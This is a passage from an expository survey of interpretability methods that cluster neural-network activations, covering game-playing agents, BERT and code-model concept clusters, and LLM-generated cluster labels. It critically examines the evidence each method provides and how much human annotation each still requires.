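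This labelling differs from the labelling behind Broden. Once somebody has written code to find the ball, it can label all 120,000 states automatically, but it doesn't work for Seaquest. t-SNE made the map using only the activations, and the labels were used afterwards to draw the boundaries and name what was inside them.

### What the map revealed

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks at the top of the screen. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel at one side and send the ball through it. The ball then keeps destroying bricks from above without the risk of falling past the paddle. On the map, three clusters belonged to the digging phase and differed in the ball's position and direction. Every path from these clusters to the later ones passed through a single point, where the agent had just finished the tunnel.

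One of the later clusters came from a bug in the emulator, the program that runs the old game. The ball sometimes passed through a tunnel that was not quite finished. The network estimated a high reward for these states, as it did for the other tunnel states. No coded property described the bug, and the researchers' test for a tunnel, at least one column clear of bricks, would presumably have excluded these states. Somebody had to look at the frames in the cluster to notice the bug.

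Zahavy and colleagues take this cluster as a sign that the network represents how the game works and not only the pixels. The example is suggestive, but frames with a ball above an unfinished tunnel also look different from most others, so visual similarity alone could explain the cluster. That explanation is even more likely in Pacman, where the frames in each cluster shared a pattern of remaining bricks and a player location. Because the maze is always the same, two such frames would look nearly identical.

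Seaquest shows why a well-separated cluster needs careful interpretation. The player steers a submarine, shoots enemies, rescues divers and has to surface for oxygen. The network's activations for states with a diver on board formed their own clusters, but the agent had not learned to rescue divers. The network's reward estimate did not rise when a diver was on board or within reach, and the saliency maps suggested that the agent sometimes mistook divers for enemies and shot at them. It never collected more than two divers, although the large reward requires six.

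Colouring the map by time showed that the Breakout agent repeatedly returned to states with only a few bricks left, where the ball bounced in a fixed pattern without hitting any of them. People can easily describe a problem like this once they see it on the map, but they first have to think of colouring the map by time.

### Automatic clustering in the same group

Zahavy and colleagues also developed an automatic alternative, the semi-aggregated Markov decision process (SAMDP). A Markov decision process is a standard way to describe a game by its states, the actions available in each state, the chances of moving from one state to another, and the rewards. SAMDP replaces the thousands of individual states with a small number of clusters and treats each move from one cluster to another as a "skill". If the agent enters a low-oxygen cluster at step 40 and moves to a surfacing cluster at step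 52, it has used a skill lasting 12 steps.

The clusters come from a version of k-means that takes time into account. Ordinary k-means compares each state with the centroids separately. SAMDP also includes the w states before it and the w states after it, and picks the cluster i with the smallest

Σⱼ ‖xⱼ − μᵢ‖², for j from t − w to t + w

where t is the current step. Suppose each state has just one coordinate, the centroids are 0 and 10, and five successive states are at 1, 2, 6, 1 and 2. Ordinary k-means puts the third state in the second cluster, because 6 is closer to 10 than to 0. With w = 1, the sum covers the states at 2, 6 and 1. It is 4 + 36 + 1 = 41 for the first centroid and 64 + 16 + 81 = 161 for the second, so the state stays with its neighbours. This prevents clusters from flickering, but it can also hide a real event that lasts a single step.

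For the Atari games, the researchers ran k-means on each state's two t-SNE coordinates and the network's reward estimate, all rescaled to the same spread. They had also tried clustering the activations without t-SNE, but found that the t-SNE version was fast and gave good results. The clusters therefore reflect t-SNE's distortions, including its unreliable distances between groups. Running t-SNE again on the same agent and recorded states might produce different clusters.

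The clusters k-means finds also depend on whether the coordinates separate the agent's tasks. Zahavy and colleagues showed this with a small maze in which an agent fetches a ball and brings it back. The two routes overlap, so clustering by position mixes the outward journey with the return. For every state after the agent reached the ball, the researchers changed the coordinates from (x, y) to (2L − x, y), where L is the width of the maze. If L is 10, the position (3, 4) stays (3, 4) on the way out and becomes (17, 4) on the way back. After this change, the clusters matched the two tasks. In Atari, the researchers hoped that the network's training had already separated tasks in this way.

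The researchers tried only 15 to 25 clusters and values of w from 1 to 7, because they judged smaller models too simple and larger ones too cumbersome to analyse. They then selected a model automatically, using four criteria: how well it reproduced the network's reward estimates, how close points were to their centroids, how rarely the agent changed clusters, and how predictable those changes were.

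None of the 10,000 control models built from random clusters scored better than the chosen model. These controls are easy to beat because random clusters ignore both distance and time, while the criteria favour tight clusters in which the agent stays for a while. Almost any grouping of nearby points should score better than random clusters, including a grouping based only on similar pixels.

The Breakout result was more informative. SAMDP found most of the structure that the researchers had found by hand, and its clusters agreed with the manual ones. The researchers displayed the average frame of each cluster, in which only what the frames share stays sharp, and drew arrows for the skills. They left out skills shorter than two steps and transitions with a probability below 0.1, which keeps the diagram readable but could hide a rare mistake. Both analyses used t-SNE of the same network, so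 their agreement shows that k-means can replace drawing boundaries by eye, but it is weaker evidence that the boundaries are important to the network.

Another experiment tested whether the clusters are useful. The researchers built a model from 100 recorded runs and estimated how the agent moved between clusters in the best and worst runs. In 60 new runs, they "ejected" the agent as soon as its movements between clusters looked more like those in the worst runs. The runs without an ejection had a higher average reward than the full set, by 36% in Breakout, 20% in Seaquest and 4.7% in Pacman. Nobody took over the controls after an ejection, so the gain comes from leaving out poor runs, not from better play. Still, it shows that the clusters contain information about how well the agent is doing, and the only labels needed were the game's own rewards.

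### Learning the clusters together with the agent

Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal built the clustering into the agent's training in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games* (2024). They published it at a conference as *Enhancing Interpretability in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Semantic Clustering* (2025), and claim that their method removes the need for "extensive manual annotation".

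Zhang and colleagues objected that Zahavy and colleagues had coded properties separately for each game and that t-SNE is unstable. In their conference slides, they added that the earlier work had no automatic clustering. This is true of the five-step procedure, but SAMDP, which Zahavy's group produced at about the same time, did cluster automatically.

Their strongest objection is that Atari scenes hardly change, so a cluster may group states because they mean the same thing or only because they look alike. They therefore studied CoinRun, Ninja, FruitBot and Jumper from Procgen, a collection of games that generates new levels. In Ninja, the agent travels from left to right, jumps over ledges and scores by touching a mushroom at the far end. Two jumps in different levels can have different surroundings, so a cluster that contains both is better evidence that the network represents jumping.

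The agent processes a state s as follows:

1. A feature extractor, the first part of the network, turns s into an activation f(s).
2. A small projection network g reduces the activation to a point with two coordinates, g(f(s)).
3. A codebook holds eight learned points, called entries. The state goes to the cluster of the nearest entry, and the number of that entry is its code, k.
4. The network expands k into a vector as long as the activation and combines the two. The last part of the network uses the result to choose an action.

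The codebook works like the one in Yu and colleagues' method for language models, except that here the clustering happens while the agent is learning. Training reduces a total loss:

L = L_game + c × (w₁ × L_projection + w₂ × L_codebook)

L_game is the usual loss for learning to play. The weights w₁ and w₂ set the importance of the other two losses. The control factor c rises as the agent improves, which limits the influence of those two losses early in training, when the activations are not yet well organised.

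### How the projection preserves distances

To calculate the projection loss, Zhang and colleagues first give every pair of states i and j in a training batch a similarity:

d(i, j) = (1 + ‖f(sᵢ) − f(sⱼ)‖² / α)^(−(α + 1)/2)

The value of d falls as the squared distance between the two activations grows, and α controls how quickly. When α is large, the curve is close to the familiar bell curve. Dividing each d by the sum of d over all pairs gives p, so the p values add up to 1. The same calculation on the projected points gives q.

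Suppose α is 1, so that d is 1 / (1 + squared distance), and three activations lie on a line at 0, 1 and 3. Their squared distances are 1 for the first two, 4 for the last two and 9 for the outer pair. The d values are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 0.8, counting each pair once. Dividing each by 0.8 gives p values of 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125.

The projection loss compares these with q:

L_projection = −Σ p log q

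If the projection keeps the distances unchanged, q equals p and the loss is 0.90. If it moves the middle point from 1 to 2, next to the wrong neighbour, the first two q values swap and the loss rises to 1.24. Training therefore moves the projected points towards an arrangement with the same neighbours as the original.

This method is close to t-SNE, with two differences. Zhang and colleagues use the same curve, with the same α, on the map and in the original space to preserve the original distances as far as possible, while t-SNE uses a different curve for each. More importantly, they train a network to place the points instead of moving the points directly as t-SNE does, so the trained network can also place any new state on the map.

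### How the codebook assigns and learns clusters

In a simplified example, a state is projected to the point (1, 2) and there are only two entries, at (0, 0) and (1.5, 2.5). The squared distance is 1² + 2² = 5 to the first entry and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 to the second, so the state goes to the second cluster.

The codebook loss is this smaller squared distance:

L_codebook = ‖sg[g(f(s))] − e‖²

where e is the nearest entry. The operator sg, for "stop-gradient", tells the training algorithm to treat the projected point as fixed, so reducing the loss can only move the entry. With a step size of 0.1, the entry at (1.5, 2.5) moves to (1.4, 2.4), and the squared distance to the point falls from 0.5 to 0.32. Over many states, each entry moves towards the middle of the points assigned to it, much like a k-means centroid.

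Zhang and colleagues adapted this loss from the vector-quantised variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE), a network that compresses an input into a code and rebuilds the input from it. The original loss has one term that rewards accurate rebuilding, one that moves the entry towards the point, and one that moves the point towards the entry. They dropped the rebuilding term because they had no use for rebuilt frames, and the term that moves the point because it would disturb the distances the projection is meant to preserve.

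### Whether the clusters describe an ordinary agent

The stop-gradient keeps the codebook loss from pulling points together, but the projection loss can still change the agent. In standard t-SNE, the activations are fixed and only the map changes. Here the feature extractor is still learning, so p can change too. If the three activations in the example were equally far apart, every p would be 1/3, and even a perfect projection would have a loss of 1.10. When two of them are close and the third is distant, a perfect projection has a loss of 0.90. So the network can reduce this loss by bunching some activations together, whether or not that helps it play.

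Zhang and colleagues report that joint training makes the clusters in the agent's own activations denser, which they count as an advantage because the clusters become easier to tell apart. But their research question was whether reinforcement learning produces clusters without an extra constraint, and a comparison on CoinRun makes this difficult to answer. When they applied t-SNE to an agent trained in the usual way with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the points spread out without clear clusters, while the agent trained with their module had many small, distinct ones. The method they used to find the clusters therefore seems to produce at least part of the clustering.

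The code k also goes into the choice of action, so the agent can learn to rely on it, which an ordinary agent cannot do. Zhang and colleagues found that the two kinds of agent got similar scores, so the module does little harm to play. But similar scores do not imply similar activations, as Bau and colleagues' rotation experiment showed.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which a stop-gradient prevents the module from shaping the agent. This is a fairer design for explaining an agent that has already been trained. Joint training makes more sense for an engineer who is building a new agent and wants its states to be easy to group.

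### The stability test

To compare the learned projection with t-SNE, the researchers collected about 25,000 states from CoinRun. They ran 64 copies of the game for 500 steps each and saved each state with probability 0.8. The agent took a random action with probability 0.2 and otherwise followed its policy, to reach a wider range of situations.

Removing half of the states changed the t-SNE map drastically, and using a different random seed changed it again. The remaining points in the learned projection did not move in either case.

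This helps anyone who wants to compare recordings, because a region of the map keeps its meaning from one day to the next. But it is weak evidence that the clusters are meaningful. The projection is a fixed function after training, so it would always give the same state the same coordinates, however many other states there are, even if the clusters were meaningless. The randomness now comes from training the agent instead of making the map. Testing for it would require training several agents from different seeds and comparing which states they group together. An analyst who names the clusters of one agent may have to start again with the next, just as people have to relabel the units of a retrained network.

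### What 15 evaluators thought of the clusters

Zhang and colleagues described the clusters in words, using average frames and videos. In Ninja, for example, one cluster was "making small jumps" and another "touching the mushroom". They then asked 15 people to check the clusters from three games. They cut recordings into clips wherever the agent moved to a different cluster and grouped the clips by cluster. Each person watched the clips for two of the three games, so each statement got ten ratings per game.

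The evaluators rated their agreement with three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree): the clips in a cluster showed the same skill, the clips matched the description, and the clusters helped the evaluator understand the agent's decisions. The mean ratings ranged from 4.10 to 4.50. FruitBot did slightly worse on two statements, for which the mean minus one standard error was 3.99 and 3.92. The researchers suggest that its descriptions were harder to judge because they used terms such as "near" and "far" for the agent's distance from a wall.

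People who had not developed the method found the clusters sensible, which is encouraging, but these evaluators received the descriptions instead of writing their own. Someone who has just read "making small jumps" will probably look for small jumps in the clips and may overlook anything else. Asking the evaluators to write descriptions first would have shown whether they independently noticed the same thing.

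The study also describes no control with random clusters, so it is hard to judge a mean of 4.3. An agent in Ninja spends much of its time running and jumping, so randomly chosen clips might also seem to show one skill, especially if the description is general enough. A mean of 4.3 would be much less impressive if random groups had scored 3.9 than if they had scored 2. Ghorbani and colleagues' odd-one-out test avoided this difficulty because guessing is right only one time in six.

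### Comparing trained and untrained agents

Successive frames of a game are usually almost identical, so even an untrained network will tend to put them in the same cluster. Zhang and colleagues compared trained agents with untrained ones and measured how often the agent moved between clusters. A lower rate means each cluster covers a longer stretch of play.

| Game | Rate of transitions, untrained | Rate of transitions, trained |
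|---|---|---|
| FruitBot | 0.283 | 0.108 |
| Ninja | 0.271 | 0.268 |

If the rates are transitions per step, the untrained FruitBot agent changed clusters about every 3.5 steps and the trained one about every 9. This fits the claim that training organises states into longer episodes of behaviour. In Ninja, training made practically no difference, with both agents changing clusters after a little under four steps.

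The untrained rates are already low compared with 7/8, or 0.875, the rate expected if the frames came in random order and eight clusters were equally common. Most of the continuity in both games therefore seems to come from the similarity of successive frames. This matters especially for Ninja, because Zhang and colleagues use it as their main illustration and point to clusters that persist over time and recur in three separate episodes.

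The Ninja clusters could still be meaningful despite this comparison. A trained agent probably reaches more of the level and switches more often between running, jumping and landing, which would raise the rate even if each cluster were more coherent. An untrained agent might stay near the start and produce a long series of similar frames. A cleaner test would feed the same recordings to both networks, so that only the activations differed.

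### Removing the carrot from a frame

In Jumper, the agent looks for a carrot using a radar that points towards it. Zhang and colleagues removed the carrot from a frame and ran the edited frame through the network. The state stayed in the same cluster.

This kind of test can reveal more than looking at average frames, because it changes one thing at a time. The result suggests that the carrot's pixels did not determine the cluster, at least in the frame shown. The radar may have still pointed to the carrot's old position, in which case the agent had not lost much information. Removing the carrot and the radar separately, in many frames, would help to test this explanation.

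An unchanged cluster is also only weak evidence that the activation hasn't changed. In the earlier example, the point at (1, 2) belonged to the entry at (1.5, 2.5). It could move to (0.5, 1.5) and still belong there, since its squared distance would be 2 to that entry and 2.5 to the other. So an edit can change the activation considerably without changing the code. It would be more informative to measure how far the point moved and compare that with how far it moves when something unimportant is removed, such as a patch of the background.

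### Which human work disappeared

People did different jobs in the manual procedure, in SAMDP and in the jointly trained method:

| Task | Manual procedure | SAMDP | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code properties for each game | People | Not needed | Not needed |
| Draw the boundaries | People | K-means with a time window | Codebook |
| Set the number of clusters | People, while reading the map | Four criteria, within a range set by people | People, in advance |
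| Work out what the clusters mean | People, with frames, saliency maps and coded properties | People, with average frames | People, with average frames and videos |

Zhang and colleagues set the number of clusters to eight by hand. They also tried 4 and 12 and found that the agents did not play any worse. But game scores are a poor way to choose the number, because a codebook can leave the agent's play unharmed and still be too coarse to interpret. Some of the eight clusters hold two meanings. The researchers provide a viewer that shows the frame behind any point on the projection, and it reveals smaller groups inside the clusters. Using it is much like clicking through the Atari map in 2016, except that the analyst starts with the clusters already drawn.

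This still saves a lot of work. With eight clusters per game, the three games in the rating study needed only 24 descriptions, and nobody had to write code to find the ball or read the oxygen level. But the coded properties were also useful for checking the clusters' names. If somebody names a Seaquest cluster "low oxygen", the coded oxygen level can show within seconds how many of the cluster's states have a full tank. A description such as "making small jumps" has no such measurement, so checking it against thousands of frames means watching them or writing code to detect small jumps.

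## Naming the clusters, and the human work that remains

A clustering algorithm returns each cluster as a list of members, and a person has to work out what the members have in common. Zhang and colleagues needed only 24 descriptions for their three games, but a single layer of a language model can have a thousand clusters. Dalvi and colleagues had people go through some of the clusters they had found in BERT and recorded in detail what naming them involved.

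### Two questions about each BERT cluster

The annotators saw each cluster as a word cloud, in which the more frequent words are larger, along with the sentences the words came from. They answered two questions with "yes", "no" or "don't know or can't judge":

1. Is the cluster meaningful?
2. Can it be combined with its sibling to form a meaningful group?

The annotators saw the second question only if the cluster had a sibling, which is another cluster on the same branch of the tree. For example, clusters of US rock bands and UK rock bands are siblings that together form a cluster of rock bands.

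After each "yes", the annotator named the group with an existing label or a new one. The list of labels started empty and grew with each round. This sped up the work but let early choices influence later ones. The labels form a hierarchy, such as "semantic:entertainment:sport:ice_hockey", and a cluster can have several. A cluster of German footballers' first names at the start of sentences would get one label each for Germany, football, first names and position in the sentence.

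Dalvi and colleagues drew 279 of the 1,000 clusters in BERT's last layer at random. Three annotators judged them, and a consolidation step settled disagreements. They found 243 (87.1%) meaningful, which suggests that roughly 840 to 900 of the layer's clusters are meaningful by the same standard. Of the 187 clusters with a sibling, 142 (75.9%) formed a meaningful group with it.

The annotators ended up with 174 different labels, although an appendix gives 183. Meaning accounted for 152 of the 174, spelling or form for 11, grammatical word classes for 10 and position in the sentence for one. The annotators had instructions to consider meaning first, which probably contributed to this imbalance.

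To measure agreement, the researchers used Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where P is the observed rate of agreement and Pₑ is the rate expected by chance. For whether a cluster is meaningful, P was 0.917 and κ was 0.61, which implies that Pₑ was about 0.79. Chance agreement is this high because most answers are "yes". For whether siblings can be combined, κ was 0.64. By a common convention, values above 0.6 count as substantial agreement.

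However, these figures compare each annotator with the consolidated answer, not the annotators with one another. If the consolidated answer was the majority's, then in a two-to-one split one of the three annotators disagrees with it, but two of the three pairs of annotators disagree with each other. The 8.3% disagreement with the consolidated answer would then mean 16.6% disagreement between annotators, and κ would fall to about 0.2. Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly every answer is the same, but the evidence that people agree on which clusters are meaningful is still weaker than it appears from the κ of 0.61.

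### From 279 clusters to a million labelled words

The published dataset, BERT ConceptNet, contains 997,195 labelled instances, each a word in a particular sentence. Dalvi and colleagues labelled these automatically, using a simple linear classifier trained to recognise activations from the annotated clusters. On held-out data, 75% of its assignments were correct. They ran it on 2 million new sentences and kept an assignment only if the classifier's confidence was above 0.97.

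The three annotators each answered 466 questions (279 + 187), giving 1,398 answers in total. Labelling each of the 997,195 words separately would have required almost 3 million answers from them, over 2,000 times as many.

Clustering accounts for only part of this saving. The clusters averaged about 210 words, so the 243 meaningful ones probably contained around 51,000 words, or 110 per question. The classifier then multiplied the number of labelled words by about 20, and it could have done much the same with 51,000 words labelled individually by people. Judging a whole cluster also takes longer than judging one word, so the saving in hours is smaller than the saving in answers.

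The million labels are also less reliable than the 279 judgements. If the classifier's precision had stayed at 75%, about 250,000 labels would be wrong. The confidence threshold should reduce that number, but the classifier's test used words from the annotated clusters, and most words in new text belong to none of them. The classifier can only assign words to those clusters, so the threshold has to filter out all the other words. People would need to check a sample of the new labels to measure how well it does this.

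Even with these savings, Dalvi and colleagues call annotation expensive. They had people label only the last layer and compared the other layers using existing linguistic tags. BERT has 13 layers to cluster, counting the embedding layer, which makes 13,000 clusters at 1,000 per layer. Annotating them all at the same rate would take about 65,000 answers.

### Reusing existing labels

In *ConceptX*, Alam, Dalvi and colleagues (2022) built this shortcut into an annotation platform. A program first tags the words in the text with established categories, such as parts of speech or entries in WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. A cluster that matches one of these categories gets its tag automatically. People then answer the same two questions, using a word cloud, sentences and a Google search. Alam and colleagues give BERT ConceptNet as an example of the platform's use and say that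 six linguists annotated it, so the three annotators for each cluster may have come from those six.

The tags require no new annotation because people did that work earlier. The part-of-speech tagger that Dalvi and colleagues used on BERT's clusters was trained on 36,557 tagged sentences. The tags also bring back the familiar categories that clustering was supposed to go beyond. For example, BERT's clusters of percentages and its clusters of amounts of money both get the tag "cardinal number". The tag is correct but hides the difference between them, and an annotator who sees it may not look for anything more specific.

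Code is easier to tag because programming languages have exact grammars, so a parser can label every token without human annotators. In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025) clustered token representations from the last layer of CodeBERT, a language model trained on code. In 328 of the 350 clusters, at least 90% of the tokens had the same syntactic tag. But the clusters shared only 36 tags, an average of nine clusters per tag, so most clusters still needed a more specific name.

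### Asking a language model for the name

Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023), in *Can LLMs facilitate interpretation of pre-trained language models?*, gave ChatGPT the words in each cluster and asked for a short label. They used it to name 39,000 clusters from several language models. To check the quality, three people rated its labels for 269 BERT clusters that also had human labels:

| Question | Majority answer | Kappa |
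|---|---|---|
| Is the label acceptable? | 244 yes, 25 no | 0.71 |
| If acceptable, is it accurate or imprecise? | 181 accurate, 60 imprecise | 0.34 |
| Is it better than the human label? | 82 better, 121 equal, 58 worse, 8 without a majority | 0.56 |

Of the 269 labels, 90.7% were acceptable but only 67% were accurate, and the raters often disagreed about which ones were accurate. (The paper's text gives a kappa of 0.31 for accuracy instead of 0.34.) ChatGPT's label was at least as good as the human one in 75.5% of cases. The comparison may favour ChatGPT, because it wrote ordinary phrases such as "Terms related to ice hockey", while the human labels were strings of tags.

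ChatGPT labels clusters by meaning more often than human annotators do (85.5% of clusters, compared with 68.4%) and by spelling or form less often (1.1%, compared with 16.7%). For example, it called a cluster of third-person singular verbs "Actions/Events in News Articles". When Mousi and colleagues changed the prompt to ask for a sequence of letters that the words share, ChatGPT corrected all its mistakes on clusters of that kind. But someone had to suspect that the words shared letters before writing that prompt.

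Other mistakes came from leaving out the sentences, which Mousi and colleagues did to save money. ChatGPT labelled a cluster of cricket scores "Numerical Data" until they added ten sentences as context. After setting aside failures with other known causes, they tried this on 40 clusters where the human label had been better, and ChatGPT's label improved for 11.

A content filter blocked the request for a label in ten cases, including one for a cluster of words about crime and assault. The researchers also couldn't get a label for a cluster of racial slurs in a model trained to detect hate speech. This is a serious gap if the goal is to check whether a model has learned something offensive or biased, because the filter is most likely to block the clusters that matter.

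Sharma and colleagues started with human labels too. Computer science students labelled 500 clusters from the code models, and the researchers then gave the job to GPT-4o. Without the surrounding code, it labelled "<" an opening bracket where the symbol restricted a type. The researchers added context and examples from the annotated clusters, and corrected the prompt after reading through the errors. They also reduced 1,724 raw labels to 43 standard ones, partly by hand. People no longer had to name every cluster, but they still had to write examples, diagnose mistakes and decide which labels meant the same thing.

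With the improved prompt, 95.8% of GPT-4o's labels were acceptable. 83.2% of its semantic labels were better than the students', but only 38.4% of its syntactic labels were. The results are promising, but they rest on the judgment of a single expert who already knew the list of categories, so they don't show whether other experts would agree.

For their final annotation, the researchers gave another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fixed dictionary of semantic labels. This makes clusters easier to compare, but as with Network Dissection, the dictionary may lack the right word. A label for unclear cases helps, and 21 clusters received it.

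### What the language model gets to see

Language models usually name a cluster from a small sample of its members. In *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026), Mistral-Small-24B receives up to 20 of a cluster's most frequent tokens, four excerpts containing them, and the ten most frequent predictions for the next token. It writes a label of two to six words. Suppose 10% of a cluster's occurrences are unrelated to the rest. Four excerpts chosen at random would include none of them 66% of the time (0.9⁴), and the label would probably sound more accurate than it is.

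*Beyond Linear Concepts* treats the labels as "hypotheses for inspection" and doesn't use them in the clustering or in the scores that evaluate it. This is sensible because a bad label can't change which activations are grouped together. But some of the paper's summaries of the kinds of concepts found depend on the labels.

In *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet named 64 clusters of texts, writing a title, a description and rules for what to include or exclude for each. It received examples close to each centroid, which are probably more alike than the cluster as a whole. It also received texts from neighbouring clusters as counterexamples, which should discourage names that are too broad, as with Bouanani and colleagues' contrasting images.

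A language model then read all 64 descriptions and assigned each new text to a cluster. It was correct 56% of the time, compared with 1.6% for guessing. No person had to label the new texts, because the clustering provided the right answers. The descriptions were evidently informative. The errors could be due to poor descriptions, to the model misreading the texts, or to clusters that overlap so much that no description would separate them.

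### Names for clusters that may have no meaning

The human annotators had found no meaning in 26 of the clusters ChatGPT was tested on, but ChatGPT named 21 of them. Mousi and colleagues attribute this to its ability to process large amounts of text. It may well have recognised some relations the annotators missed, such as surnames from a sport they did not follow. But it had been asked for a label, and a fluent model can usually produce a plausible one for almost any list of words.

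*Human-interpretable clustering of short-text using large language models* (2024) proposes having the model name randomly created clusters as well, a control that was also missing from Zhang and colleagues' rating study. If ChatGPT readily named those, we could learn very little from its score of 21 out of 26. Human annotators should take this test too, since they can also find a connection between unrelated words.

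The same paper reports that ChatGPT was poor at identifying how people expressed themselves, as opposed to what they wrote about. Different versions of ChatGPT also interpreted the clusters differently, so a researcher who repeats the naming a year later could get different concepts from the same clusters.

In *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT what a cluster had in common with a particular input, to help people understand a classifier's prediction. Four annotators assessed 50 examples and mostly rated ChatGPT's text as neither a help nor a hindrance. When the classifier's prediction was wrong, ChatGPT mostly answered that there was no relationship, and most annotators considered this a hindrance. Yet such an answer can be a useful warning that something is wrong with the prediction, and a model that always found a relationship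 would not give that warning.

Another approach is to remove doubtful clusters before naming the rest. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) applies it to 80,000 clusters of tags, which are text written by a language model rather than a network's activations. Filters removed about 17,000 clusters, or 21%. The named clusters still included many near-duplicates, so a program merged them.

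A filter like this would also save work on clusters of activations, but people would have to decide how coherent a cluster must be. The filter could also remove clusters that are important to how the network works. Dalvi and colleagues note that BERT may have learned relations between words that people cannot understand, and giving every cluster a name would reveal those relations no better than filtering them out.

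### Picking the nearest word from a list

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, avoid asking for a description at all. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from CLIP, so their features are directions instead of clusters. CLIP places images and text in the same space, and each direction can therefore be compared with words:

1. Take the 20,000 most frequent English words.
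2. Run each word through CLIP's text encoder to get its position in the space.
3. Give each feature the word with the highest cosine similarity to its direction.

In a made-up example with two coordinates, a feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the list contains "bridge" at (0.8, 0.6), "lisbon" at (0.96, 0.28) and "fence" at (−0.8, 0.6). The cosine similarities are 0.96, 0.80 and 0, so the feature's name is "bridge". If "bridge" were not on the list, the name would be "lisbon".

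In a similar case in practice, two features were both named "bridges", though one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When Rao and colleagues added those phrases to the list, the features got the more specific names. When they removed "bridge" instead, the names became "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a prominent arch bridge and a prominent suspension bridge, respectively.

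The procedure names every feature, including those that respond to nothing in particular. In a user study, people looked at the images that most activated each feature and rated whether the images shared a concept and whether the name fitted. Features whose direction was close to their word did better than those with low similarity, some of which had no clear meaning. Leaving low-similarity features unnamed would therefore prevent some bad names, but someone has to choose the cut-off, and a meaningful feature could also have low similarity because its name is missing from the list.

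Rao and colleagues also used the names to describe clusters. They ran k-means on how strongly each feature responded to photographs of scenes, then looked up the strongest named features at each centroid. One cluster, for example, contained farming concepts and photographs. Once the features have names, naming the clusters takes almost no extra work, but errors in the feature names carry over to the clusters. The method also relies on CLIP's shared space for images and words. A game-playing agent's activations have no such connection to English, so a researcher would need another way to match them with words.

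### Where people still supply information

The table shows where each procedure uses human information. "None" means the step needs no new human labels, though the models it uses may have learned from human-written text or captions.

| Procedure | Construction | Selection | Naming | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Labelled images for about 1,200 concepts | The same labels | Names come with the labels | Raters judge the names |
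| TCAV | Example pictures for each concept | None | People choose the concept first | Comparison with random pictures |
| MILAN | About 60,000 human descriptions | None | A model trained on those descriptions | Comparison with human descriptions |
| ACE | Categories of the training photographs | The same categories, to score importance | People describe the clusters | About 30 people pick the odd one out |
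| Clusters in game-playing agents | None beyond the game's rewards | None | Researchers watch frames and videos | 15 people rate clips and descriptions |
| BERT ConceptNet, Dalvi and colleagues | None | None | Annotators write 174 labels | The same annotators judge each cluster |
| ConceptX, Alam and colleagues | None | None | Existing tags first, then people | People judge each cluster |
| ChatGPT labels, Mousi and colleagues | None | None | ChatGPT, with prompts that people revise | Three people rate 269 labels |
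| Discover-then-Name, Rao and colleagues | None | None | CLIP and a list of 20,000 words | People rate features and names |

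## Testing whether the clusters say anything about the network

A cluster with a sensible name can still be an arbitrary division of the data. K-means returns as many groups as the analyst asks for, even if the activations don't fall into groups.

### Splitting a single bell curve

Take a large number of values from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. It has one peak and no gaps, so there is nothing to separate. K-means with K = 2 separates it anyway:

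1. The boundary settles at 0, because the curve is symmetric.
2. The upper centroid is the mean of the positive values, √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, and the lower one is −0.80.
3. The average squared distance to the nearest centroid is 1 − 2/π ≈ 0.36, compared with 1 before the split.

Two centroids therefore explain 64% of the variance. Three would explain 81% and four 88%. These percentages measure how well the centroids summarise the values, not whether the values form groups. They also depend on the number of dimensions. The same cut through a round cloud in 100 dimensions explains only 0.64%.

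The two halves can still be easy to name. If the values were people's heights, "tall" and "short" would be accurate names, even though k-means drew the line between them at a place where nothing changes. So a cluster can have a real meaning without being a separate group, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Five tests help to find out what a set of clusters is worth:

| Test | What failure looks like |
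|---|---|
| Repeat the clustering with other random seeds and other inputs | The same activations are grouped differently each time |
| Cluster the activations of an untrained network | Its clusters are just as easy to interpret |
| Cluster the raw inputs | Words or pixels alone produce the same groups |
| Ask judges to tell real clusters from mixed ones | The judges do no better than guessing |
| Change an activation and watch the output | Moving it to a cluster's centroid does no more than an equally large random change |

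### Clusters in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct

A September 2026 study applied two of these tests, the judging and the changed activations, to Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The study is a single author's forum post and has not been peer reviewed, but it describes its method in enough detail to show what each test involves.

The author took 50,000 documents from the Pile, a public collection of text, dropped the short ones and cut the rest to 512 tokens. Running them through the model gave nearly 25 million activations at layer 20. The author centred a random million of these, scaled them to length 1 and divided them into 64 clusters with k-means. The author then used k-means to split every cluster in two, and did this five times in all, which gave 64 × 2⁵ = 2,048 clusters. Each of the nearly 25 million activations was then assigned to the nearest centroid.

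The author found clusters of adjectives, verbs, nouns, place names and drug codes even among the first 64. The noun cluster split into physical things and social or abstract ones, and the physical things split again into objects and spaces. Several of the smallest clusters contained the word "in", but in different settings: after a verb, in medical text, and at the start of a sentence.

The verb cluster split less sensibly, with "is", "was", "are" and "be" on both sides. This is to be expected given the bell curve. Going from 64 clusters to 2,048 takes 1,984 splits, and the procedure had to make all of them, so some will cut through a single group instead of following a real division.

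### Other seeds and other inputs

K-means splits any large sample from the bell curve close to 0, so the clustering would pass a test of stability even though the curve has no separate groups. A round cloud in two dimensions would fail the test, because a split in any direction is as good as any other. An unstable clustering is therefore a bad sign, but a stable one doesn't show that the data has separate groups.

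Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested how much an SAE's features depend on the random seed that sets its starting weights. They trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed. Because features have no natural order, the researchers paired them using the Hungarian algorithm, which gives each feature in one SAE a different partner in the other and maximizes the total similarity of the pairs.

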